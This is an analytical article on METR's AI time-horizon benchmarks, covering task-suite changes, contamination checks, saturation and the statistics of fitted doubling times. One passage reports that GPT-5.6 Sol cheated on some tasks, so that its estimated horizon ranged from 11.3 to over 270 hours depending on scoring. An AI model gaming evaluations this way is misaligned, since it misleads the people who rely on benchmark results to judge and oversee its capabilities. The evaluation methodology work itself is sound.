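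The critic did not accuse any company of doing this deliberately. Most tasks in that range involve cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, and AI companies have their own reasons to train models on both. If they do, horizons on METR's tasks will grow faster than horizons on software work that companies care less about.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon depended heavily on a few tasks. The model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was just under an hour because it failed every task of two to four hours. TH1.0 had only six tasks of that length, mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of text. The critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity for safety reasons. If this guess is right, a company's policy on one subject shortened the longest horizon METR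 had measured at the time.

The critic was right about how sensitive the estimates are. By the calculation used for the table, solving two more of 14 tasks nearly doubles the horizon at a slope of 0.87. The claim about training on the same topics is harder to test. In his March 2026 analysis for METR, Barry removed every publicly available task, and most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. This is good evidence that companies' models had not simply memorised published tasks. Removing public tasks is a poor test for training on similar problems, because the private tasks cover the same subjects.

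The critic also argued that METR's method produces the exponential trend almost automatically, and that a horizon is just a benchmark score in different units. Using only each model's overall success rate and a fixed slope of 0.7, the critic calculated horizons that grew as steadily as METR's.

If tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time, a model that solves 60% of them will have a horizon about 60% of the way up that scale, whichever curve METR fits. The choice of tasks therefore partly determines the horizons, but it doesn't explain why the trend is steady, because METR doesn't choose when companies release models that reach each score. If progress had stalled for a year, the horizons would have stalled too.

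A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many different curves fit the results reasonably well and that all of them give an exponential trend. Even a deliberately crude straight-line fit gave one. The growth also remained in Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible re-analysis.

The critic's last objection was that human time predicts difficulty only among the SWAA tasks, which take seconds. A commenter had an AI assistant rerun METR's public code without those tasks. Average success fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of human time, about the same as the 7.2 points for all tasks. But human time explained only 51% of the variation in success, compared with 83% for all tasks. This weaker relationship makes it matter more which tasks METR happens to have at each length.

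### Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. In TH1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks are public: one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, and all five RE-Bench tasks. The public listings include a request that AI developers not train on the tasks.

When Barry refitted the curves using only the 194 private tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. No other model's horizon changed nearly as much. To find the cause, he compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not solved every time.

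| Public task | Source | Success rate of Opus 4.5 | Success rate of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT chat RL | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Rust code contests | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Which does worse | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the four RE-Bench tasks. Each is eight hours long, a length at which the suite has few other tasks. METR's labels also suggest that each is its own family, in which case each gets full weight when METR fits the curve.

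By a rough calculation, adding five tasks is enough to raise a horizon from 7 hours 11 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, an increase of 67%. Suppose an agent solves half of 26 tasks that take about eight hours. Adding five more that it always solves raises its success rate to 18 out of 31, or 58%. At a slope of 0.6 per natural-log unit, close to the slope for Opus 4.6, the horizon grows by about 70%.

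Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Opus 4.6 may also have done well on the RE-Bench problems for an innocent reason, since they involve optimising something, such as a program's speed or a model's accuracy, and it does unusually well on that kind of work in other tests too. Barry suspected that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate.

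Neither figure is the true horizon, because the longer one gives a lot of weight to a kind of task that Opus 4.6 is especially good at, and the shorter one leaves out real successes. But the choice between them changes what METR's chart appears to show. Lee noted that 12 hours was twice the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. GPT-5.2's horizon was therefore about six hours, so Opus 4.6 loses most of its lead if its horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes instead.

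### What happened when METR changed the tasks

The move from TH1.0 to TH1.1 is a useful natural experiment because METR estimated horizons for the same AI models on two different task sets.

Only 102 tasks, or 45% of the new suite, carried over unchanged from the old one. METR removed 15 tasks, apparently 13 from HCAST and two from RE-Bench. It changed the definitions of 27 others, the human times of 13, and both for another 13. It also added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the original paper but had since passed METR's quality checks.

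| AI model | 50% horizon on TH1.0 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% | +0.2 |
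| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% | +0.1 |

Between TH1.0 and TH1.1, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. GPT-5 is 4.0 doublings ahead of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on TH1.0 and 5.9 doublings ahead on TH1.1. The models were the same, so nearly two doublings of apparent progress came from the change in measurement. This is also why METR's doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

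METR's switch of testing software from Vivaria to Inspect could have caused some of these shifts. When METR compared the two on the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Models scored higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher with Inspect on 31. Only three of these differences were statistically significant, and METR saw no pattern in the outliers.

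On the old tasks, o3 did worse with the new software, and on the new tasks its horizon was about two hours with either version. The rise in o3's horizon therefore can't be due to the software.

METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, because the model was about to become unavailable. Its horizon still fell by 35%, which must be due to the change in tasks and chance variation between runs. For the November 2023 version, the software may also have contributed, since GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell by a similar proportion when METR switched to Inspect.

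Adding tasks, dropping them, rewriting their instructions and correcting their human times can all move a horizon, but METR reported only the combined effect, so it is harder to tell which change mattered most. Flatter success curves would produce the pattern in the table, except that they should raise Opus 4.5's horizon most, and it rose much less than GPT-5's. METR has published the data for both versions, so anyone could recompute the horizons using only the 102 unchanged tasks and see how much of the shift remains.

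The revision changed the trend more than errors in human times seem to. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated, while the new tasks shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about 20%.

Horizons from different versions also shouldn't be compared. METR tested both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 on TH1.0, and their horizons were 122 and 94 minutes. On TH1.1, o3's horizon is 121 minutes, so comparing that with Claude Sonnet 4.5's TH1.0 horizon makes the two models look equally capable. It is easy to make this kind of comparison by accident with the 19 models that METR did not re-estimate.

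### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

TH1.1 has few long tasks, which explains METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on it. Suppose 26 tasks take about ten hours each and five take about 20, roughly as in TH1.1, and an agent's slope is 0.6 per natural-log unit. The table shows how many of the 31 tasks the agent should solve on average.

| 50% horizon | Average number of the 31 long tasks solved |
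|---|---|
| 16 hours | 17 |
| 32 hours | 20 |
| 64 hours | 23 |
| 128 hours | 25 |

Doubling an agent's horizon from 16 to 32 hours adds only three successes. If each task were an independent trial, the total would have a standard deviation of about 2.7, so METR often couldn't tell the two horizons apart. Many long tasks also belong to families of related tasks, which makes the total vary more.

The two agents would differ even less on shorter tasks. At this slope, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should solve 84% of one-hour tasks, and an agent with a 32-hour horizon should solve 89%. The shorter tasks therefore mainly determine where the curve starts to fall, and the estimated horizon depends on how steeply METR's fit extends the curve from there.

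A task suite is saturated when an agent fails too few tasks to show where its success rate drops to 50%. This can happen before the agent solves every task. When METR called TH1.1 nearly saturated, the best agents were still failing some long tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the most extreme example. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's horizon on TH1.1 at 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Another way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours. METR considered none of the figures robust.

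The longest figure is 24 times the shortest and nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. In the hypothetical suite above, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours solves about 16 of the 31 long tasks, one with a horizon of 71 hours solves 23, and one with a horizon of 270 hours solves 27. Rescoring 11 tasks from failures to successes would move the horizon from a day and a half of human work to more than a month and a half.

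Cheating makes any benchmark harder to score, but it would matter less on a suite with enough long tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had clearly failed many tasks of 50 or 100 hours without cheating, those failures would have limited its horizon under every scoring rule. TH1.1 had no such tasks, so the scoring of a few disputed runs determined whether the model's estimated horizon was slightly shorter than Opus 4.6's or more than 20 times longer.

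Saturation may also affect which models get an estimate. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident enough in its estimate. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, but as more models become too capable for the task suite to measure well, it will be confident in fewer estimates.

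### The suite METR introduced in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November 2026 report that AI capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure."

Their suite still measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, according to Newsroom America. It has much longer tasks, and it also has open-ended ones that are hard to score automatically.

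According to Faisal, the longest horizons, now about a working week, are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon would be a third longer than the longest task in TH1.1, so METR could not have measured it with the old suite. For the strongest models, the November estimates therefore replace TH1.1 figures above 16 hours, including "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and the two longer figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. TH1.1 is still the right suite for comparing older models that METR tested on it, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

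To bound a horizon of 40 hours, a suite needs tasks much longer than 40 hours, because an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.87 per natural-log unit, an agent with that horizon still succeeds on a quarter of tasks that take 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. With a slope of 0.6, it succeeds on a quarter of tasks that take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. A shallower curve therefore requires METR to build longer tasks, and it is harder to find people to time on them.

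The report by Kinniment and colleagues includes robustness checks, an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizons, and another on how they estimated difficulty and timed people. These parts are worth consulting before relying on any one of its horizons.

The open-ended tasks address a long-standing criticism. Witkin called METR's earlier tasks contrived, largely because a computer has to be able to score them, which rules out work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America describes two of the new tasks that depend on judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

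These results are hard to express as a horizon. An evaluation that METR's staff find useless doesn't obviously correspond to any number of human hours, and other graders might disagree with them. A horizon that combined these tasks with checkable ones would also depend on the proportion of each, much as the horizon of Opus 4.6 depended on five RE-Bench problems. A week-long horizon is better read as describing tasks with checkable answers.

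Two tasks are too few to measure how good models' judgment is or how quickly it is improving. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but he said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

### How to tell that a suite no longer bounds a horizon

When the upper limit of a model's 95% interval exceeds the longest task in the suite, METR has no tasks long enough to rule out horizons near that limit. The longest task in TH1.1 is 30 hours. The upper limits for GPT-5 (eight hours) and Opus 4.5 (about 12 hours) are well below that, but those for Opus 4.6 (66 hours) and Mythos Preview (55 hours) are above it.

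Another check is how the agent does on the longest tasks. METR's page on time horizons has a chart that shows every TH1.1 task as a point, coloured by the agent's success rate, with the fitted curve drawn through them. If the suite bounds the horizon, many tasks should be longer than the horizon, and the agent should fail most of them. If the agent succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data.

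It also helps to know how much an estimate changes when METR makes a different but reasonable choice. Removing the public tasks changed most horizons by 5 to 10%, but it changed Opus 4.6's by 40%. Using a different rule for cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by a factor of 24. Changes as large as the last two mean that a few runs or tasks determine the horizon. Without such comparisons, readers can't judge whether this is true of a published estimate.

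Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that show whether human time tracks difficulty for AI, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. For the horizon of about a week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, the relevant numbers are how many tasks in the new suite take more than 40 hours, how many of those METR timed people doing, and how many the model failed.

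## Fitting a doubling time to a small number of models

To get a doubling time, METR fits a line to the horizons of successive AI models. Kwa and colleagues set out the procedure in 2025, and METR kept it for TH1.1:

1. Pick the models. METR uses frontier models, meaning those whose horizon was the longest measured when they came out.
2. Give each model a date, which is the day its developer first announced it publicly.
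3. Take the base-2 logarithm of each horizon.
4. Fit a straight line, log₂(horizon) = a + b × date, by ordinary least squares. This method picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical gaps between the points and the line.
5. Convert the slope. Since b is the number of doublings per day, 1/b is the number of days per doubling.

Ordinary least squares gives every model equal weight, even though some horizons are estimated much more precisely than others. Kwa and colleagues also tried weighted least squares, which can give more weight to the more precise estimates, and found that the choice made little difference to the trend.

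Some release dates in METR's fit may not match the models tested. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when METR ran its tests, so METR tested the closest available models and used the originals' release dates. OpenAI advertises these replacements as equivalent. If they are better than the originals, METR's trend line starts too high and its doubling time is too long.

### A worked example

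The table shows four frontier models from METR's January 2026 estimates on TH1.1. The last column gives the horizon that the fitted line assigns to each date.

| AI model | Release date | Days since the first | Horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm | Horizon on the line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 0 | 60 | 5.91 | 74 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 51 | 121 | 6.92 | 99 |
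| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 164 | 214 | 7.74 | 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 273 | 320 | 8.32 | 356 |

The average day is 122 and the average logarithm is 7.22. Multiplying each model's distance from the average day by its distance from the average logarithm gives four products, which add up to 370. The squared distances from the average day add up to 44,490. The slope is the first sum divided by the second, 370 / 44,490 = 0.0083 doublings per day, so the doubling time is about 120 days.

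The textbook 95% interval for a slope depends on how far the points typically lie from the line, which here is 0.34 doublings, or a factor of about 1.26. Dividing 0.34 by the square root of 44,490 gives the slope's standard error, 0.0016. With many points, the interval would extend about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With four points it extends 4.3 standard errors, because fitting the line leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the typical gap. The interval for the slope runs from 0.0015 to 0.0152 doublings per day.

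That range is 66 to 688 days, which includes every doubling time METR has published from its own suites. Four models from one year are therefore not enough to distinguish a doubling time of three months from one of seven.

### Why the interval is lopsided in days

The slope's interval is symmetric, at 3.0 plus or minus 2.5 doublings a year. The doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope, so its interval extends much further toward slow doubling times than toward fast ones. Raising the slope from 3.0 to 5.5 doublings a year shortens the doubling time by 54 days, while lowering it to 0.5 lengthens the doubling time by more than 560 days.

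If the interval for the slope includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit. This happens when Claude 3.7 Sonnet is left out of the example. The other three points lie almost exactly on a line with a doubling time of 158 days, but fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimated slope. It runs from a doubling every 74 days to no growth.

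Leaving out a different model also changes the estimate. Without o3 the doubling time is 111 days, without GPT-5 it is 124, and without Opus 4.5 it is 95. The first and last models matter most because least squares weights each point by its distance from the average date. An error of one doubling in Opus 4.5's horizon would change the slope 3.6 times as much as the same error in GPT-5's.

In a short series, the date assigned to each model can also change the estimated doubling time. Companies sometimes announce a model well before they release it. If o3 were dated two months earlier, the doubling time would be about 144 days instead of 120.

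### Published doubling times

Most of the figures in the next table come from METR. Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days to the models in their paper (an earlier version gave 212), and METR published the other TH1.0 and TH1.1 fits in January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons in May 2026. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post, applied the time-horizon idea to a separate benchmark and had AI models estimate how long the tasks take humans. The 3.6-month figure for the November 2026 suite that Kinniment and colleagues used comes from Faisal, who cited The Information.

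The last column gives the growth factor per year, 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Models released | Task suite | Frontier models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1.0 | 12 | 207 days | 166 to 240 | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.0 | 17 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 for the three oldest | 14 | 196 days | not published | 3.6 times |
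| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.0 | 14 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 11 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.0 | not stated | 109 days | not published | 10 times |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | not stated | 89 days | not published | 17 times |
| June 2023 to February 2026 | WeirdML | not stated | about 5 months | not stated | 5 times |
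| Not stated (80% horizons) | METR's | not stated | 4.2 months | not stated | 7 times |
| Up to late 2026 | November 2026 suite | not stated | about 3.6 months | not stated | 10 times |

Kwa and colleagues' paper reports 12 frontier models in one place and 11 in another. The two counts of 14 are calculated from other figures. Three of METR's 17 record-setting models on TH1.0 came out before 2023, which leaves 14. Adding those three to the 11 on TH1.1 gives the 14 in the combined series.

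The 89-day doubling time is the shortest in the table and one of the least certain. METR published no interval with it, and the fit uses fewer models than the fits that start in 2023. Kwa and colleagues had already expressed little confidence in their own fit to 2024 and 2025 because it used only seven frontier models. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, another forum post, counts only six models in METR's original 2024 trend.

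A small difference in doubling time can mean a large difference in annual growth. The post's title refers to tenfold growth a year, which is a doubling every 110 days, while a doubling every 89 days is 17-fold growth a year. METR described the change in doubling time from 165 days on TH1.0 to 131 days on TH1.1 as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time fell by about 20%, but the growth rate is inversely proportional to it and rose by 26%.

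The fits that start in 2019 give a doubling time of 196 days on both suites. This agreement isn't much of a confirmation, because both fits begin with the same three TH1.0 horizons. Those points have the most influence on the slope because they are furthest from the average date.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of five months and calls it fairly consistent with METR's seven. METR's fits for models since 2023 are a better comparison, because the WeirdML data start in June of that year. Those fits give 4.3 months on TH1.1 and 5.4 on TH1.0, so the agreement is closer than the post claims. This is a useful check because the tasks are completely different. The human times are weaker evidence, because an AI model estimated them and nobody timed people on the tasks. If the model systematically overestimated the times for long tasks, the trend would be too steep.

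### What METR's intervals measure

METR's intervals are much narrower than the 66 to 688 days in the worked example, mainly because METR has more models over a longer period. With 11 models instead of four, the textbook interval extends 2.3 standard errors either side instead of 4.3. The standard error also shrinks as the dates spread out, and doubling the time span with the same number of models halves it. A long window has a drawback, because the fit assumes that horizons grew at one steady rate throughout.

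METR also calculates its intervals differently, by fitting a line to the models' horizons in each bootstrap resample and taking the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times. Every resample uses the same models, so the interval reflects how the doubling time might have differed with other tasks, but not with other model releases. The textbook interval does reflect variation from which models were released, because it is based on how far the models' horizons fall from the line. Neither interval covers every source of uncertainty, and for a trend based on a few models, the choice of models may matter more than the choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues did resample the models as well, but only in one row of their analysis of projected dates.

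Bootstrap intervals can be lopsided in the opposite direction from textbook ones. The interval around 207 days extends 41 days down and 33 up, while the one for models since 2023 on TH1.1 extends 24 days down and 30 up. The first interval extends further down because some resamples produced unusually fast growth, probably due to the long upper tails of the strongest models' horizons.

### Why the slope can be more certain than the horizons

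Each horizon in the worked example is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, but the doubling time can still be fairly precise. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number adds the same amount to every logarithm, which moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope.

Many errors in horizons affect all models similarly, because METR tests every model on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope more than any one horizon. This is also why ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times barely moved the doubling times.

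The size of the effect depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If a horizon's standard error is σ doublings and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, the standard error of the slope is

σ × √(1 − r) / √(sum of squared distances from the average date)

If the 95% interval for each model's horizon extends a factor of two in either direction, σ is 0.51 doublings. With independent errors, the 95% interval for the four-model doubling time would be 77 to 280 days. With a correlation of 0.8 between the models' errors, it would be 96 to 161 days. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation as long as each resample uses the same drawn tasks for every model.

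The formula covers only errors in measuring horizons. Both ranges are narrower than the textbook one because the formula leaves out any departure of the models' true horizons from a straight line.

### When the errors are not shared

The protection disappears when an error affects only new models. Suppose a suite includes several long tasks on a subject that AI companies only began training for in late 2025. Opus 4.5 solves them, and its horizon comes out 50% longer than on a balanced set of tasks, while the three older models are unaffected. In the example, this would raise its horizon from 320 minutes to 480 and shorten the doubling time from 120 days to 97.

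The bootstrap would not reveal this problem. Most resamples would still contain most of the favourable tasks, so the doubling times would cluster around the wrong value.

METR's tests contain errors of this type, such as the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, after it had published the January figures used in the worked example. If the correction reduced Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and left the others unchanged, the doubling time would be 138 days.

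The new tasks in TH1.1 had a similar effect, because they lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. METR noted that the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days lies within the TH1.0 interval of 129 to 211 days, but it is only just inside. As METR pointed out, that interval also describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give. Because the two suites share many tasks, comparing the change from 165 to 131 days with the interval understates how large the change is.

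Models released far apart are also less likely to share errors. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds depends on the shortest SWAA tasks and Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours, so an unusually easy batch of long tasks would raise Opus 4.5's horizon but not GPT-2's. Such an error has little effect on the long trend. The horizon grew by about 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, so an error of a full doubling at one end would change the average growth rate by only about 8%.

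### Which models belong on the line

METR fits its trend to frontier models to track the best AI available, so that a cheap, small model released in 2025 doesn't lower the line. But whether a model set a record depends on its measured horizon, which is partly due to luck.

Suppose five equally good models come out in the same few months and METR measures each with a standard error of half a doubling. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five horizons will be about 0.58 doublings too high on average, or 50% too long. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it will be about 20% too long. The models whose horizons came out too short mostly drop out of the trend, so their errors don't offset the overestimate for the record-setter.

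A bias like this steepens the trend only if it grows over time, and it probably does. METR had few models to compare in the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so luck could have little effect on which one had the highest estimate, while in 2025 strong models came out every month or two. An extra 0.26 doublings at the end (the 20% case) would hardly matter over 13 doublings, but it would be about a tenth of the growth over the 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5.

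The order of releases also affects which models count as frontier models. METR's January table lists ten models from 2025 with TH1.0 horizons, and seven of them set a record when they came out. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 173 minutes. Five days later Anthropic released Opus 4.5, with 289 minutes. A line through all seven gives a doubling time of 147 days. If OpenAI had released its model a week later, it would not have set a record, and a line through the other six would give 129 days, even though the models' horizons would be the same.

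The worked example leaves out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it has no TH1.1 horizon. The four models in the example give a doubling time of 124 days on TH1.0 and 120 days on TH1.1. For this period, the choice of models therefore affected the estimate more than the change of suite did.

When METR moved to TH1.1, it left some models out because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the software that runs them, or were so far behind the frontier that they would probably not affect the trend. METR also warns on its page of current estimates that it may skip some new releases.

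A missing model near the middle of the series has little effect on the estimated doubling time. But if the strongest recent models are missing because METR's tasks are too easy to measure their time horizons, the line is fitted only to weaker models and the estimated doubling time is too long.

### What one more model does to the fit

Adding a model to a long series usually moves the trend only a little. The March 2025 version of METR's paper predates o3 and puts growth from 2023 to 2025, on tasks other than SWAA, within 11% of the rate since 2019. The current version includes o3 and puts recent growth about 20% faster, but the overall doubling time moved by only five days. Other changes between the versions may also have contributed to these differences.

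In a short series, one model can greatly change the fitted doubling time. The table shows the fits after adding a fifth model to the four in the worked example. For Claude Opus 4.6, it uses the horizon estimate and the two limits of its 95% interval, as Lee reported them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it uses the three horizons that METR got in June 2026 from different ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated.

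| Fifth model | Horizon on TH1.1 | Doubling time with five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 120 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 101 minutes | 118 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5 hours, the lower limit | 154 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours, the estimate | 109 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 66 hours, the upper limit | 70 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours, cheating counted as failure | 150 days |
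| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 71 hours, another way of scoring those runs | 85 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | more than 270 hours, cheating counted as success | 64 days or less |

Opus 4 was not a frontier model, because o3 already had a longer horizon. Adding it to the fit barely changes the doubling time, since its release date is close to the middle of the series.

Opus 4.6 is the last model in the series, and varying its horizon within its interval is enough to give doubling times from 70 to 154 days. GPT-5.6 Sol came seven months after Opus 4.5, and the choice of how to score its cheating affects the fitted doubling time more than the other four horizons combined.

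These fits leave out the other 2026 models, and including them would reduce the effect of any single model. They also mix horizons from before and after METR's correction in March. But they show the value of checking how much a doubling time based on recent models changes when the newest model is removed. In a fit to only the first four models, removing Opus 4.5 shortens the doubling time from 120 days to 95, because its horizon is below the line fitted to the other three.

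## Whether growth in horizons has sped up

METR's fits give a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Either growth sped up around 2024, or the shorter figure reflects the small number of models and the tasks METR tested them on.

### The competing shapes

Let H be the longest horizon of any AI model at time t, measured in years. METR's trend line is a single exponential:

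log₂ H = a + b × t

Here b is the number of doublings per year, and it never changes. If growth sped up once, at time T, the formula needs another term:

log₂ H = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The new term is zero until T and then adds c doublings per year. On METR's chart this gives two straight lines that meet at T.

The remaining possibility is growth that is always speeding up, which forecasters call superexponential. The simplest formula for it adds a squared term:

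log₂ H = a + b × t + c × t²

In another version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. If the first takes d days, then n doublings take d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) days. With d = 131 and r = 0.9, infinitely many doublings would fit into 1,310 days, so the formula must fail before then.

The table shows how many times longer horizons become under four assumptions.

| Growth in horizons | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
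|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.6 | 13 | 48 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 6.9 | 48 | 330 |
| First doubling in 131 days, each later one 10% shorter | 8.6 | 210 | 146,000 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 17 | 290 | 5,100 |

After one year the second and third rows differ by only 25%, far less than the error in a single horizon estimate. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 400. Data can therefore distinguish a slow exponential from a fast one fairly soon, but distinguishing a fast exponential from superexponential growth takes longer.

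### How much data it would take

After a year, the 89-day and 196-day doubling times predict horizons that differ by a factor of 4.7. A typical 95% interval extends about a factor of two either side of the estimate, so if a model's estimated horizon matched one prediction, its interval would normally exclude the other.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of one hour on TH1.1. The slow trend predicts 3.6 hours for Opus 4.6, and the fast trend predicts 17. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours that excludes the slow prediction. The more cautious estimate, which allows for error in the human times, is eight hours. That is almost exactly midway between the two predictions on a logarithmic scale and implies a doubling every four months.

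In another year, an eight-hour horizon would grow to 29 hours on the slow trend and 137 hours on the fast one, both beyond the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting TH1.1. A new suite can measure longer horizons, but METR would have to run older models on it too, because changing the tasks can make growth look faster. The move from TH1.0 to TH1.1 shifted some models' horizon estimates by more than one doubling, and the two trends' predictions differ by only 2.2 doublings after a year.

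A straight line can also fit six years of data well even if growth has recently changed, so a high R² is weak evidence against such a change. Suppose a new model came out every six months from early 2019 to early 2025, and horizons doubled every seven months until the start of 2024 and every four months after that. A single line through those 13 points has an R² of 0.99, and the last model's horizon is only 1.7 times the line's value, which is within the usual error of one horizon estimate.

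### The evidence in METR's horizons

Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, the most recent model in their paper, was above the long-run trend. If the old trend had continued with its usual scatter, a model would land that far from it about six times in 1,000 (p = 0.006). The result held when they changed the method, for example by using graded scores instead of pass or fail. They concluded that growth in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster.

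One surprising model is limited evidence, because testing each of the paper's 12 frontier models separately would have given about a 7% chance that at least one reached that p-value by luck. The models released after o3 are more informative, because they should have returned to the old trend if o3's high measurement was luck. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 222 days after o3 with 2.6 times o3's horizon on TH1.1. That is a doubling every 158 days, faster than the paper's 207-day trend even from o3's high starting point.

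The size of the speed-up depends on the task suite. On TH1.0, horizons doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and every 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. With TH1.1 figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, those become 7.3 and 5.0 months. The speed-up is about 20% with the TH1.0 figures and nearly 50% with the TH1.1 figures, so more than half of it appeared when METR changed the tasks. The January doubling times also predate METR's (2026) correction of a curve-fitting mistake that had made the trend look steeper.

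The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can also make steady progress look like a speed-up. This can explain some of the growth after GPT-4, but not the growth in 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes. The four TH1.1 models from that year still give a doubling time of about 120 days, but the interval is 66 to 688 days.

More complicated curves need more data than METR has. A single exponential has two unknowns, a version with a squared term has three, and an exponential whose growth rate changes at an unknown date has four. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. Fitting four unknowns to seven points leaves three degrees of freedom for judging the fit. Choosing the date of the change after looking at the chart also makes a change look more certain than it is.

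### Moss's comparison of four trajectories

Jonas Moss, whose February 2026 analysis also questioned METR's 80% horizons, tested several shapes directly. Instead of fitting a line to finished horizons, as METR does, he estimated everything together, using the same item-response model:

log odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. In METR's method, the corresponding slope is a property of the AI model.

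Moss then assumed that ability follows a curve over time, with a random amount added for each model because models released on the same day aren't equally good. He tried four curves on the TH1.1 data, which ran up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in horizons
- a quadratic, which he chose as the simplest superexponential curve
- a power law, which can bend either way and turned out to bend upwards
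- a saturating curve, which levels off

All four fitted almost equally well. Moss scored them with leave-one-out cross-validation, which sums the log probabilities that a fit gives to results it has not seen. The scores differed by at most about six points, or about 0.002 for each of the more than 3,000 model-task pairs in TH1.1. All four had a Brier score of 0.067.

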